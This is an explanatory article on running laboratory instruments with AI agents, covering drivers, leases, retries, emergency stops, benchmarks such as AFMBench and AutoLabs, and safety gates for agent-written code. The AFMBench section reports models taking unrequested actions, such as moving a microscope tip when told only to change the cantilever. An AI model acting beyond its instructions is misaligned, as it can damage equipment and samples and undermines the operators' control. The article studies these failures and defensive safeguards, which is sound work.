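Some instruments have no interface for other programs, so a person operates them by clicking in a window on the laboratory's computer. Anthropic says that MHS doesn't yet work with such hardware and that the company is working with manufacturers to build drivers into these devices. Yet noze reports that Carnegie Mellon's plate reader, which measures light from the small wells of a plate, had only an on-screen interface. The post doesn't explain how the team connected it. They may have used a driver that operates the window with a script, which would give the rest of the system a programming interface.

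The other two main devices in that laboratory were only somewhat easier. The robot arm's scheduler monitors a folder and runs any job file that appears there, and the liquid handler accepts commands only through an old Windows scripting system. Instruments described as "programmable" range from those with a documented interface to those controlled through a folder of files.

Drivers that work by clicking buttons on a screen are fragile. If a driver enters a wavelength of 450 nm and clicks "Start" while a warning about an open lid covers the button, the click has no effect, but a simple driver will still report success. A safer driver reads the wavelength back from the screen, checks for unexpected messages and waits for a new results file before it reports that the measurement has finished. The driver's description should include the instrument's software version, because an update that moves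 the button can break the driver.

An agent could also look at the screen and choose where to click. It might cope better than a script with a button that has moved, but its clicks can vary from run to run, and it could change a setting that no one meant to expose. For routine measurements, a tested script is easier to check, and the agent can help write it.

A robot can also operate the equipment physically. The mobile robot at the University of Liverpool works with unmodified instruments in a laboratory built for people. Zhu and colleagues note that this approach reduces the work of writing drivers but still requires some, and the robot needs a description of its own reach, grip and speed.

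For a measurement that happens twice a week, the cheapest driver may be a tool that messages a technician, like the A-Lab's alert about clean sample holders. The agent needs to know when the technician is at work, how long the task usually takes and how the technician will confirm that it is done.

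## Instrument state, exclusive use and retries

An agent can learn from a good description what an instrument can do, but not its current condition. An instrument's state is everything about it and its contents that affects what the next command will do. A pipetting robot's state includes the position of the arm, the tip on the pipette and the amount of liquid in each well.

The same command can therefore have different results. If the robot has a clean tip, "dispense 50 microlitres into well B3" adds the right liquid. If the tip still contains some of the previous sample, the command contaminates the well, and if B3 is already full, the well overflows. Software also has state. Zhu and colleagues go too far when they describe tool calls as stateless and instantaneous, since a simulation job is neither. But a programmer can usually undo a mistake in a database by restoring a saved copy, which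 isn't possible once two liquids have mixed.

Most instruments can also serve only one experiment at a time. Suppose agent A moves a microscope stage to 10 mm and then requests an image. If agent B moves the stage to 20 mm between these two commands, A receives a sharp image of the wrong place. Both agents sent valid commands, so neither gets an error.

### When a command times out

If an agent tells the robot to dispense 50 microlitres into an empty well and gets no reply, the agent can't know whether the network lost the command or only the reply. Dispensing isn't idempotent (doing it twice has a different effect from doing it once), so a retry could leave 100 microlitres in the well.

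A common remedy in software is a request identifier, a unique label for each intended action. Ordinary code in the agent's software should create the label before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry, since a model that writes the call again might generate a different label. The program that controls the robot logs each label, and if one arrives a second time, it returns the earlier result without moving the pump again. The `id` field of an MCP request doesn't serve this purpose, because it only matches a reply to its request, and a retry normally gets a new `id`.

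The control program can still crash at a bad moment. If it logs the action as done and crashes before the pump moves, the log shows liquid that isn't there. If it waits until afterwards, a crash can leave liquid in the well without a log entry, and a retry will double it. It is safer to write one entry before the action and another after it:

| Log after the restart | Liquid in the well | Next step |
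|---|---|---|
| No entry | None | Send the command again |
| "Started" only | Anything from 0 to 50 microlitres | Measure the well |
| "Started" and "finished" | 50 microlitres, unless the tip was blocked | Return the saved result |

In the middle case, the agent needs to read the state before it repeats the command. A balance under the plate would show whether the water was dispensed, because 50 microlitres of water weigh about 50 milligrams. The agent must first make sure that no earlier command is still waiting. Otherwise it could find the well empty and resend the command, and the robot would carry out both.

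Some robots can't measure what is in a well. Their software calculates the volume from its log of the commands it has carried out, so reading the state doesn't help when that log is in doubt. The request identifier doesn't help either, because nobody knows whether the action it refers to took place. The agent can discard the well and start in a clean one, or ask a person to look if the sample is irreplaceable. Retrying can do harm even when the agent knows the first attempt failed. At Genentech, according to noze, repeated pipetting in one well produced more of the bubbles that had caused the error.

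The Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) only partly protects against repeated commands. It treats every physical action as a task, so an agent that knows the task's identifier can request its status instead of sending the command again. For risky operations, each human approval works only once, which also blocks a repeat. But Zhu and colleagues recommend standing permissions for frequent operations that are hard to reverse, which would probably include dispensing, and they don't describe a check for repeated commands under those permissions.

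### Leases

LAP deals with exclusive use through leases. A lease is a time-limited, exclusive right to use an instrument. An agent requests one from the Instrument Agent, the program that represents the device, or from a coordinator that manages several devices. A simplified lease for a heating block might look like this:

```json
{
  "resource": "heating-block-2",
  "holder": "agent A",
  "mode": "exclusive",
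  "grantedAt": "10:00",
  "expiresAt": "11:00",
  "epoch": 7
}
```

Agent A must include proof of this lease with every task it submits. If it doesn't renew the lease before 11:00, the heating block becomes available to others, so a crashed agent can't hold the instrument indefinitely. If agent B requests the block in the meantime, it gets an error with the holder's name and the expiry time, and it can wait or look for another machine. Short leases free an instrument sooner after a crash, but they make a working agent more likely to lose the instrument during a brief network fault.

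The `epoch` field contains a counter that goes up with every new lease. Suppose agent A, whose lease has the number 7, sends a command at 10:58 to heat the block to 95 °C, but the network delays it. A's lease expires at 11:00. At 11:02, agent B receives lease number 8 and loads samples that spoil above 40 °C. When A's command arrives at 11:05, the Instrument Agent rejects it as expired because its number is lower than the current 8, so the block does not heat B's samples.

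Checking the time would also catch this command if the clocks agree. If a coordinator issued the leases and the Instrument Agent's own clock ran ten minutes slow, A's lease would still appear valid at 11:05. The counter works without a clock, as long as the Instrument Agent has a record of lease 8 before A's command arrives.

The counter doesn't catch a command that A sends twice under lease 7, so the laboratory still needs request identifiers. It also has no effect on commands that bypass the Instrument Agent, such as those from the manufacturer's software or the buttons on the front panel.

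LAP doesn't specify what happens to a task that is still running when its lease expires. If an agent crashes two hours into a sixteen-hour X-ray scan, the lease will run out while the scan continues. The Instrument Agent should then make the next user wait until the scan ends or somebody cancels it.

LAP requires a lease even to read an instrument's state. Several agents can hold read-only leases at once, but not while another agent has exclusive use. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a separate monitoring program from watching a furnace during an experiment. A laboratory would do better to restrict only the commands that change something.

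### Spending caps

A long series of commands can be expensive even if each one is safe, so a LAP lease can include a spending cap. The Instrument Agent adds up the listed costs of all tasks submitted under the lease and refuses any task that would exceed the cap. If each scan costs $8 and the cap is $50, it accepts six scans for $48 and refuses the seventh. The cap also stops an agent that keeps retrying a failed scan.

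An agent can set an optional cap when it requests a lease. The cap applies only to that lease, so an agent could exceed its intended budget by requesting another. To limit a whole project, a laboratory has to enforce the budget in the coordinator, which can add up costs across leases and instruments. The laboratory may also need a separate limit on machine time, because the flat price on the example InstrumentCard doesn't depend on how long the scan takes.

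### Task states and sample custody

An agent that has waited an hour for a result may assume that the task failed and submit it again. LAP adds three task states to those it takes from Agent2Agent (A2A), so the agent can see why a task is delayed. A task is in a safety hold while it waits for human approval. It enters a fault pause if an interlock trips, for example because someone opened the instrument's door, and then either resumes or fails. It is in a sample wait until the sample arrives from another instrument.

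These waits can last longer than a lease. If nobody approves a task until morning, the agent has to either keep renewing its lease all night, which leaves the machine idle, or give up the lease and risk losing its turn.

When samples move between instruments, LAP records which instrument has each one. Suppose a robot makes a powder that a diffractometer has to measure. The coordinator records the handover, but the measurement task waits until the diffractometer's Instrument Agent confirms that the powder is there. The result then includes the sample's identifier. An agent can also include a sample in its lease request, so that another agent doesn't use up the powder.

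Some of a sample's history matters for safety. If the powder reacts with air, the synthesis robot's Instrument Agent records this with its results. The coordinator and the diffractometer's Instrument Agent must check the record before anyone loads the sample, because synthesis and open-air measurement can each be safe on their own but dangerous in sequence.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that LAP can't ensure the right sample is in the machine. If a technician loaded the wrong vial, the custody record would still look correct. Scanning barcodes at each instrument helps, but a mislabeled vial will still pass the scan.

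### Emergency stop

An emergency stop has to work regardless of who holds the lease. If agent A crashes while a robot arm is moving towards a person, someone else must be able to stop the arm without waiting for A's lease to expire. In LAP, a human operator can send the stop command, as can any authenticated agent that has a lease or access credential for the instrument, or has had one since the counter last changed. The Instrument Agent must carry out the command even if the credential doesn't mention emergency stops. The command skips the queue, and the task ends as failed with a note that an emergency stop caused it.

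This rule means an agent can ruin another agent's experiment with a false alarm, but that is usually better than letting a dangerous movement continue. For less urgent cases, LAP has a cancel command that lets the instrument end the task in an orderly way. After an emergency stop, the arm may be holding a tilted plate halfway between two machines, so the next user should inspect the equipment rather than rely on its last recorded position.

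### Janelia's shared record of a microscope

Many instruments are collections of devices, each with its own state. MBF Bioscience explains that a two-photon experiment, in which a laser scans fluorescent tissue, often combines a microscope with video systems and hardware that delivers stimuli and rewards to an animal. Virginie Ruetten, a neuroscientist at Janelia, had a two-photon microscope that needed seven programs from different vendors. According to noze, users had to start the programs in a fixed order. The detectors ran in MATLAB, and the cameras ran in other software.

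In the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), Ruetten replaced this arrangement with one state dictionary, a list of names and current values such as "stage position: 10 mm" or "shutter: closed". The dictionary is in shared memory, which several programs can use at once, and any program that attaches to it can read every value. MHS developed from this idea, which came from Arco Bast in another Janelia laboratory.

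A new device has to connect only to the dictionary, not to every other program, which helps explain why Ruetten could add a camera so quickly.

A shared dictionary creates a risk of acting on stale state, meaning recorded values that no longer match the equipment. Suppose a stage moves at 5 mm per second and its driver updates the position ten times a second. The recorded position can then be off by up to 0.5 mm. If a model reads it and takes four seconds to produce the next command, the stage could have moved another 20 mm. A frozen driver is worse, because the dictionary can still list a shutter as closed long after it has opened. Neither noze nor Anthropic reports that this happened at Janelia.

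Each value should therefore have a timestamp, and programs should reject values that are too old. For actions that could cause damage, the agent can send a conditional command, such as "lower the lens if the stage is still at 10 mm". The driver checks the position immediately before moving, so the model's delay no longer matters. Agents that share a dictionary also need a lease or other lock, because they can see the same values and still send conflicting commands.

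### How laboratories already share instruments

Laboratories have long managed people's exclusive use of instruments. Janelia's scientists and their collaborators can use its fee-based microscopes at any hour. A staff member trains each user, who can then book the appropriate microscopes through a scheduling system. If one person's experiment runs late, the next person can see them at the microscope and wait. A booking doesn't by itself block a program's commands, so a laboratory that adds agents has to connect its scheduling system to the software that controls the instruments.

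Automated laboratories already do something like this. AlabOS, the A-Lab's control software, reserves devices for each task so that several experiments can run at once without conflict. Zhu and colleagues argue that developers now write such rules separately for each system, and that this leads to errors. They also claim that SiLA 2 has no reservations, but this overlooks its locking feature, which is optional for device makers. LAP's contribution, if it is implemented, would be to make leases work the same way across laboratories.

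LAP's coordinator could also use methods from supercomputer schedulers, such as giving each group a fair share of the time or letting urgent work interrupt other tasks. Interruptions do more damage in a laboratory, however. A simulation can restart from its last checkpoint, but a powder that has spent half its time in the furnace may be useless once it cools. Unless there is a danger, the coordinator should let the current step finish before giving the furnace to another user.

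## How agents fail on real laboratory equipment

Leases and request identifiers stop agents from interfering with each other or repeating a command by accident. They don't stop an agent from sending a wrong command or help it work out why an instrument has stopped. Failures on real equipment have several causes, which need different remedies.

### Five ways to get an empty well

Suppose a plate reader finds nothing in a well that should contain 50 microlitres of liquid. Any of these faults could explain it:

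| Cause | How it could leave the well empty |
|---|---|
| Wrong or infeasible command | The agent's program leaves out the step that transfers the liquid |
| Physical fault read as a software fault | Foam in the source tube blocks the transfer, and the agent rewrites its code |
| Action beyond the instructions | The agent had instructions to inspect the plate, but also washes it |
| Poor coordination | One agent assumes that another has filled the well |
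| Mechanical breakdown | The gripper jams and the plate never reaches the pipette |

A technician can narrow down the cause by replaying the logged commands with coloured water on a working machine. If the well fills, the problem was probably in the original liquid or machine, not the commands. If it stays empty, the commands are wrong, and the log should show which agent wrote them and what its instructions were.

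An empty well is easy to notice, but the preprint *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) also lists gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups, which can produce a measurement that looks sound.

### AILA and AFMBench

An atomic force microscope moves a very fine tip across a surface and measures the bending of the cantilever, the flexible strip that holds the tip. It can reveal steps a single atom high, but the tip can break if it is brought to the surface carelessly. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) connected language models to one of these microscopes through a system called AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant). They tested it on AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks they wrote.

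In AILA, a planning model reads the user's request and picks one of two agents. The microscope agent looks up sample code in the instrument's documentation, writes a Python script and runs it. If the script fails, the agent can use the error message to revise it, up to 20 times. The data agent tunes the image quality and analyses the results. An agent that can't finish a job begins its reply with "NEED HELP", and the program then passes the job on. "FINAL ANSWER" ends the session.

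AFMBench has 56 basic tasks, such as changing one setting, and 44 advanced ones, such as taking an image and calculating surface roughness. Of the 100 tasks, 69 require more than one tool and 17 require both agents. Each model attempted every task three times. The researchers checked the logs and the microscope's software by hand and gave one point for a correct result and half a point for a partly correct one.

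They tested four models, all from 2024 and now several generations old. GPT-4o did best, with 65% of the available points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 32.8%. The models also failed in different ways:

| Model | Attempts with an error | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | Faulty code (21.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | Choosing the wrong agent (28.3%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | Faulty code (32.0%) |
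| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.7% | Faulty code (32.0%) |

The 38.3% figure for GPT-4o is the sum of its four error categories. Mandal and colleagues give a total of 29%, which doesn't match their breakdown.

GPT-4o succeeded in 88.3% of attempts at tasks that only required following the documentation, 56.7% of attempts at pure calculation and 33.3% at pure analysis. Its success rate was 36.7% on tasks that combined documentation with calculation and 23.3% on tasks that combined documentation with analysis. If the two parts of a task failed independently, the expected rates would be about 50% and 29%. Combining the two kinds of work therefore seems to cause some additional failures, though the groups of tasks are small and the combined tasks may simply have been harder.

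Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides the clearest case of poor coordination. It scored 85.3% on following the documentation, nearly as high as GPT-4o, but it repeatedly confused the two agents' roles and gave experimental work to the wrong one. GPT-4o did this in only 1.3% of attempts. To check whether the software linking the agents caused the confusion, the researchers also tested Claude through MCP and got consistent results. This suggests that a standard connection isn't enough by itself to make a model choose the right agent. Claude had also scored higher than other models on written questions about materials science, so those scores were a poor guide to how well it would run an instrument.

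Giving all the tools to a single agent avoids handover mistakes, but on ten of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 58% this way and 70% with separate agents. Mandal and colleagues conclude that several agents work better than one. However, with ten tasks and three attempts at each, a gap of 12 points could easily be due to chance, and the other models showed little difference between the two setups.

#### Sensitivity to wording

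The researchers tested how much the instructions matter by giving GPT-4o one of their hardest experiments with five system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request). The model had to image graphite at six tip-force settings, calculate the average friction at each one and plot the results. The prompts varied in length, in whether they broke the job into steps, and in whether and how they explained the "NEED HELP" and "FINAL ANSWER" signals.

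GPT-4o completed part or all of the experiment depending on the prompt, and more detailed prompts worked better. The model ran at a temperature of zero, which makes its output nearly repeatable, so the wording probably explains most of the difference. This evidence comes from one model and one experiment. Some of the sensitivity may also come from AILA's design, because a program that searches free text for an exact phrase will miss a request for help that is worded differently. A tool call with a schema would give the handover a fixed form.

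#### Doing more than the user asked

GPT-4o didn't keep to its instructions in 15% of its attempts. In one case, it was told only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip, which could have damaged the tip or the sample. In another, it took an image and calculated the friction as instructed, then took further actions that nobody had requested. Other models did this too. Mandal and colleagues call the behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the models act on patterns from memory instead of the instructions.

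The extra actions were sometimes harmless, and the requested result could still be correct, so a user who checked only the final number would miss them. The comparable category accounted for only 7% of attempts by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model. This doesn't make it safer, because its code failed more often and fewer of its scripts worked well enough to take extra actions.

AILA's developers had tried to limit the damage by withholding the documentation for critical operations such as laser alignment and factory calibration. Tip movements were permitted because almost every experiment requires them, so this precaution couldn't have prevented the mistake with the cantilever.

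AILA also completed several longer experiments using GPT-4o. It tuned the microscope's feedback controller over 45 images, estimated the number of layers in a flake of graphene and identified the type of tool that had dented a piece of glass. These demonstrations don't measure how often AILA succeeds at such experiments.

### Newer tests

AFMBench's scores are of little use for judging current models, and more recent work has partly shifted to other questions. Jiang and 13 co-authors (2026) developed ProtoPilot, a system of agents for molecular and synthetic biology, along with 294 tasks based on 98 expert protocols. Their test follows an experiment from the written protocol through the code to the physical run, and checks whether each device can carry out its commands. Researchers can therefore see where a sound plan turns into a wrong command, which a single score for the final result would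 hide.

*AutoBio* (Lan, 2026) used a simulated biology laboratory to test models that control a robot's movements directly from camera images and written instructions. The models had significant gaps in precise handling, visual reasoning and following instructions. These gaps are one reason to leave such movements to fixed software, so that an agent sends "move the plate" to a tested driver instead of steering the gripper itself.

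### AutoLabs and wrong commands

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), examines wrong commands in more detail. It describes a system that turns a chemist's request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals in racks of vials. A supervising agent divides the work among five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, plan steps such as heating, and write the final procedure. The model checks the procedure, then ordinary code converts it into the robot's file format. The paper came out in June 2026, but its models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, are much older.

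The team compared 20 configurations of the system, running each one ten times. They varied the model, the number of agents, the use of calculation tools and the type of self-check. The five test experiments were:

1. eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol;
2. a set of battery electrolytes;
3. a synthesis on one plate of vials;
4. a synthesis with a second plate for diluted samples;
5. a synthesis on two plates with timed reactions.

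For each experiment, the researchers wrote a correct procedure of 6 to 21 steps. They scored the agents' steps with the F1 score, which equals 2m/(g + e), where g is the number of steps the agent wrote, e is the number in the correct procedure, and m is the number that match. If the correct procedure has 17 steps and the agent writes 18, of which 15 match, the score is 30/35, or 0.86. The researchers scored the amounts of each chemical separately, dividing the root-mean-square error by the range of the correct amounts. If the correct amounts run from 0 to 1,000 microlitres, a score of 0.03 means a typical error of about 30 microlitres.

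The best configuration for choosing steps had an average F1 score of about 0.87 across the five experiments, and the best for amounts had an average error of about 0.03. Both used o3-mini throughout, along with calculation tools and a self-check. The reasoning model made the largest difference, reducing errors in amounts by more than 85% on complex experiments.

A high F1 score doesn't guarantee a usable procedure, because F1 counts every step equally. Leaving out the heating can ruin a synthesis, while adding unnecessary water may only waste time. Panapitiya and colleagues found both kinds of mistake, along with inconsistent units and wrong volumes for chemicals that were already diluted.

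The fifth experiment shows how much a dilution error can matter. It requires sulfuric acid at 0.025 moles per litre in a total of 2 millilitres, from a stock solution of 0.5 moles per litre. The correct volume of stock is 0.025 × 2/0.5 = 0.1 millilitres, or 100 microlitres. An agent that treated the stock as pure acid would request only about 2.7 microlitres, leaving the reaction with roughly 37 times too little catalyst. A robot that can dispense so little would still carry out the command, and the chemist might conclude that the reaction is slow.

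#### What the self-checks caught

AutoLabs uses a language model for two types of self-check. In a guided check, the model looks in turn for specific common mistakes, such as the wrong rack of vials or two chemicals in one step. In an unguided check, it reviews the whole procedure for any mistake and can revise it up to five times.

According to R&D World, guided checks were better at correcting the steps, while unguided checks caught more errors in the amounts but sometimes added redundant water. However, the configuration with the most accurate amounts used guided checks. Letting the model consult earlier, validated procedures improved nearly all the experiments in one configuration but made another worse, apparently because some of the retrieved text was irrelevant or contradicted the instructions.

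People were not a reliable safeguard either. Results improved when an expert engineer worked with AutoLabs, but the expert still overlooked some mistakes, including missing stirring commands, cap settings on the wrong plate and an unwanted delay that disabled a timed experiment. A question such as "Is this concentration by weight or by volume?" only helps if the person knows the answer, and when non-expert users answered the system's questions, the procedures were less accurate than when the system relied on its own judgement.

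In the AutoLabs tests, the robot fully carried out two of the five experiments. Its software loaded the instruction files for the first four every time and had occasional problems with the fifth. A file that loads has the right format, but the chemistry may still fail, so most of the evidence for AutoLabs concerns written procedures rather than finished experiments.

### Bubbles at Genentech

Genentech ran into a different problem while testing the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). Claude was automating an assay that measures the total protein in a sample, using a pipetting robot, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Protein solutions foam easily, and the foam caused errors. According to noze, the agent tried again in the same well and produced more bubbles, so each attempt made the next one less likely to work.

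Anthropic says that Genentech's researchers had to guide Claude to recognise the errors as physical failures, which only a physical correction could fix. Possible corrections include pipetting more slowly, letting the foam settle or moving to a fresh well.

Anthropic hasn't published a count of how often this happened or specified which Claude model was involved. Still, the company had little reason to publicise a weakness in its own product unless it was real. It attributes the limitation to Claude learning about the physical world through text and images.

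The agent might also have lacked the evidence for a better diagnosis. If a pipetting robot reports only that it failed to draw up liquid, the message is the same for foam, an empty tube or a fault in the driver. Sending the same command to a well of water can help the agent tell these apart. If that works, the agent should suspect the sample before it changes its code. A camera would be quicker, if the agent can recognise foam in the image.

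### Breakdowns and human rescue

Some failures come from the equipment or materials rather than the agent's reasoning. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes such failures at Berkeley's A-Lab, where robots work through the night. A rack may jam, a sample may spill or a starting powder may run out. When the robots can't recover by themselves, work stops and a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

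The same night shift therefore counts as automated because nobody is in the room, and as supervised because somebody has to be reachable. The student may be able to restart a program or skip a sample from home, but may have to go to the laboratory to clean up a spill or free a jammed rack.

Earlier, the A-Lab's team had attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Such a device lets an agent press the button but doesn't report whether the machine started, so the agent needs a separate signal to detect a missed press.

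Such breakdowns also occur under fixed code, as the A-Lab's error records showed. A better language model would not reduce the number of jammed racks, but it might choose the right recovery procedure, so the student would be woken less often.

### AutoDNA and other successes

The most ambitious success so far is AutoDNA, a laboratory for experiments with DNA and RNA at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its six types of agent plan experiments, search the literature, suggest improvements, track reagents, write code and run the instruments. Wu, Wang and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*. The final version appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026 as *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular operations*.

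The agents use each instrument through a few "atomic services", small Python functions with plain-language descriptions. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one service to set the temperature and another to start the reaction. An agent writes these functions from the instrument's technical documents. When the agent that writes the code had these functions, it wrote a working program for a test that detects particular DNA sequences, but without them it produced only an outline with no commands that the instruments could run.

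That program initially left out a step that transfers the reagents, so the thermal cycler and the fluorescence reader would have run on empty wells. The agent found and corrected the omission by comparing the code with the descriptions of the instruments. Without being told to, it also added a command to close the tubes during heating, which prevents evaporation. The finished test agreed with manual measurements on which of eight samples were positive.

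In another experiment, the agents improved a method for building DNA one base at a time with an enzyme. Over five rounds of changes to the chemicals and timing, the average yield per step rose from 93% to about 98%, comparable to published results that people had optimised. When the agents tried to speed up the reaction, the yield fell slightly and they stopped.

In its longest published run, AutoDNA encoded digital data, made DNA carrying that data, stored the DNA, sequenced it and decoded the result. According to Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, a Japanese article on AI in the laboratory, the system carried out 11,382 operations across more than 20 instruments and recovered the data without an error.

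The result is impressive for the hardware as well as the agents. If any failed operation had ended the run, the system would have needed a failure rate of at most about one in 16,400 operations to have an even chance of finishing. The real rate may have been higher, because the system can recover from some faults. The data can also be recovered despite some mistakes, because DNA storage usually uses many copies of each strand and error-correcting codes. We can't tell from one successful run how often the system would succeed again.

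Nakamura points out that people still refilled the reagents and supplies and maintained the machines. The preprint's claim that AutoDNA works "without human intervention" therefore applies only to decisions and operations within an experiment, in a laboratory that people have stocked and prepared.

AutoDNA also handles one coordination problem, competition for instruments. One agent writes the code as if every instrument were free, and a second schedules the work and resolves conflicts. If a heater is busy, the agents can use a thermal cycler at a constant temperature instead. In the preprint, merging two similar synthesis procedures reduced the total time from about 1,435 minutes to 399. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types of Instruments* (2026) reports a 3.2-fold speed-up for simultaneous experiments in the *Nature* version.

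OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a large robotic laboratory in Boston, ran far more experiments of a simpler kind. Their system used GPT-5 to design mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best method and 27% more protein per litre. The system checked each design against a schema to make sure it was properly specified before it reached the robots.

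Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* puts the total at more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford set the previous benchmark, called the result "a pretty big deal". The article also reports that when the team gave GPT-5 access to new reagents, the model tried to fit as many as possible into each mixture and changed the amount of water to do so. A schema can confirm that the volumes in such a mixture add up, but not that the mixture makes chemical sense.

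The test suited an agent well because each mixture cost little, a bad one did no lasting damage, and the protein yield gave a clear score. Ginkgo's founders said in Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that people still have to provide the right questions and constraints. The paper had not gone through peer review at the time.

### Comparisons with people and ordinary automation

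There is little evidence on whether agents make more mistakes than people or fixed programs doing the same work. Mandal and colleagues give no AFMBench score for trained microscopists. The AutoLabs test used the expert's procedure as the answer key, so an expert would get a perfect score by definition. Yet the expert who reviewed the system's work overlooked several errors. AutoDNA's comparison with manual work is direct, but eight samples are too few to reveal a difference of a few percentage points.

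GPT-4o made an error in 38% of its AFMBench attempts, compared with at most 5% for any type of task in the A-Lab. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o, which had to write a new script for each request, while the A-Lab's software repeated a handful of procedures that people had written and debugged. A person writing 100 microscope scripts from scratch would also make mistakes, though probably fewer dangerous ones.

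A fair test would give the same requests to an agent, a trained person and a programmer writing fixed code, and would measure wasted samples and hours of human help as well as final results. The ComplexMCP study did part of this for software tools by having volunteers use the same interface as the models, but in a laboratory version each attempt would use up reagents and machine time.

The number of mistakes also depends on how many experiments are run. PNNL (2026) says that automating these procedures allows 5 to 10 times as many experiments as would be practical by hand. If the share of faulty experiments stayed the same, their number would rise by the same factor, and the people who check the results would have less time for each one.

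### Which failures better models should remove

Better models should produce fewer wrong commands. In AutoLabs, replacing GPT-4o with a reasoning model sharply reduced errors in chemical amounts without any change to the robot. Current models are much stronger than either, so most mistakes with units and dilutions should become rare, particularly if a calculation tool does the arithmetic. An agent will still get the amount wrong if the bottle is mislabeled or the user never says the stock is diluted.

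Poor coordination should also become less common. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in the same year, yet one chose the wrong agent about 20 times as often as the other, so the weakness came from the model rather than the task. A more capable model may also need fewer separate agents, but it still can't account for what another agent has done to a sample unless someone records it.

It is less certain that agents will get better at staying within their instructions. In AFMBench, the best model overall also departed from its instructions in a substantial share of attempts, and a model that writes better code can succeed at more unrequested actions. Training can make a model follow instructions more closely, but a laboratory would have to test this on its own equipment and check every command, not only the final result.

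A better model helps with physical faults if the robot has sensors that can detect them. When a protein solution causes repeated errors, for example, the model could learn to treat foam as a possible cause and request a photograph before trying again. If the robot has no camera, pressure sensor or balance, the model can only guess the cause.

Mechanical limits remain even when the agent makes no mistakes. In AutoDNA's enzyme method, the most common error was a missing base, at 2.35%, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to clumping of the magnetic beads that hold the DNA. At the average yield of 97.7% per step, about 83% of eight-base strands would be complete, but only about 10% of 100-base strands. An agent could propose stronger mixing to break up the clumps, but someone may have to install a better mixer before the robot can try it.

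## Limits and programs that work without the model

Agents will keep sending some wrong commands, so a laboratory needs ways to stop those commands before they do damage. It can put checks between the model and the machine. For routine work, it can also have the agent write a program that runs without the model once people have inspected it.

### From the command to the motor

Suppose an agent tells a centrifuge to spin at 13,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The motor can reach 15,000 rpm, but the rotor that holds the tubes can only withstand 12,000. The command can meet three safeguards, in this order:

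1. A validation gate checks the whole request before it reaches the device, using the instrument's description and the laboratory's records.
2. A device limit is a bound on one quantity, such as speed, that the driver or the device's own software applies to every command.
3. An interlock, such as a switch on the lid, blocks an unsafe action whatever command arrives.

| Safeguard | What it would stop | What it would miss |
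|---|---|---|
| Validation gate | 13,000 rpm, because the records list a 12,000 rpm rotor | The same speed, if someone changed the rotor without updating the records |
| Device limit | 16,000 rpm, even from a script that bypassed the gate | 13,000 rpm with the weaker rotor |
| Interlock | Any spin while the lid is open | An excessive speed with the lid closed |

Although the gate has the most information, it depends on accurate records and on every command passing through it. The interlock responds only to the lid but is very hard to bypass.

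Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, point out that many centrifuges have a lid interlock that no software can override, but when conditions go out of range, some incubators only raise an alarm. The laboratory's own software then has to detect the alarm and stop the experiment. If the programmer forgot to include that check, the experiment continues.

Conditions can also change after the gate has approved a command. Yang and colleagues propose Experiment-as-Code, in which a scientist or agent describes the experiment in a structured file instead of writing commands for each device. Before the run, fixed code checks that the settings are in range, the devices can carry them out and the steps are in a workable order. It then checks the current state of the laboratory before each step. A request to heat a sample to 80 °C goes ahead only if the heater is free, 80 °C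 is within its safe range and its calibration is valid for that temperature.

### Checking an agent's code and designs

A gate is harder to build when the agent writes whole programs, because a harmful value may not appear in the code. A loop that raises a voltage by 0.5 V thirty times reaches 15 V, but the number 15 isn't in the code. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that deals with this problem. It protects an experiment at Duke University that traps charged atoms with electric fields and controls them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the control scripts.

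The gate first scans each script for forbidden commands, such as those that start other programs. It then runs the script on a simulator of the control hardware, records every operation, and compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with the limits for that device. If all of them are within the limits, the gate issues a single-use permit for that script only; otherwise it blocks the script. It also blocks the script and refers it to a person if the script uses a device with no set limits or if the simulator is unavailable.

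The team prevented the agent from operating the most hazardous equipment. The gate rejects any script that operates the high-voltage line or valve of a device that releases oxygen, and the oven that supplies the atoms is not connected to the agent.

Wang and colleagues designed the gate only to protect the hardware. A script that shines a laser at a harmless but useless frequency will pass. The gate also stores its approvals so that it doesn't have to simulate an identical script again. If someone later lowers a limit, the old approvals remain valid until an operator cancels them. A limit in the device itself would still catch an excessive value in a script with an old approval.

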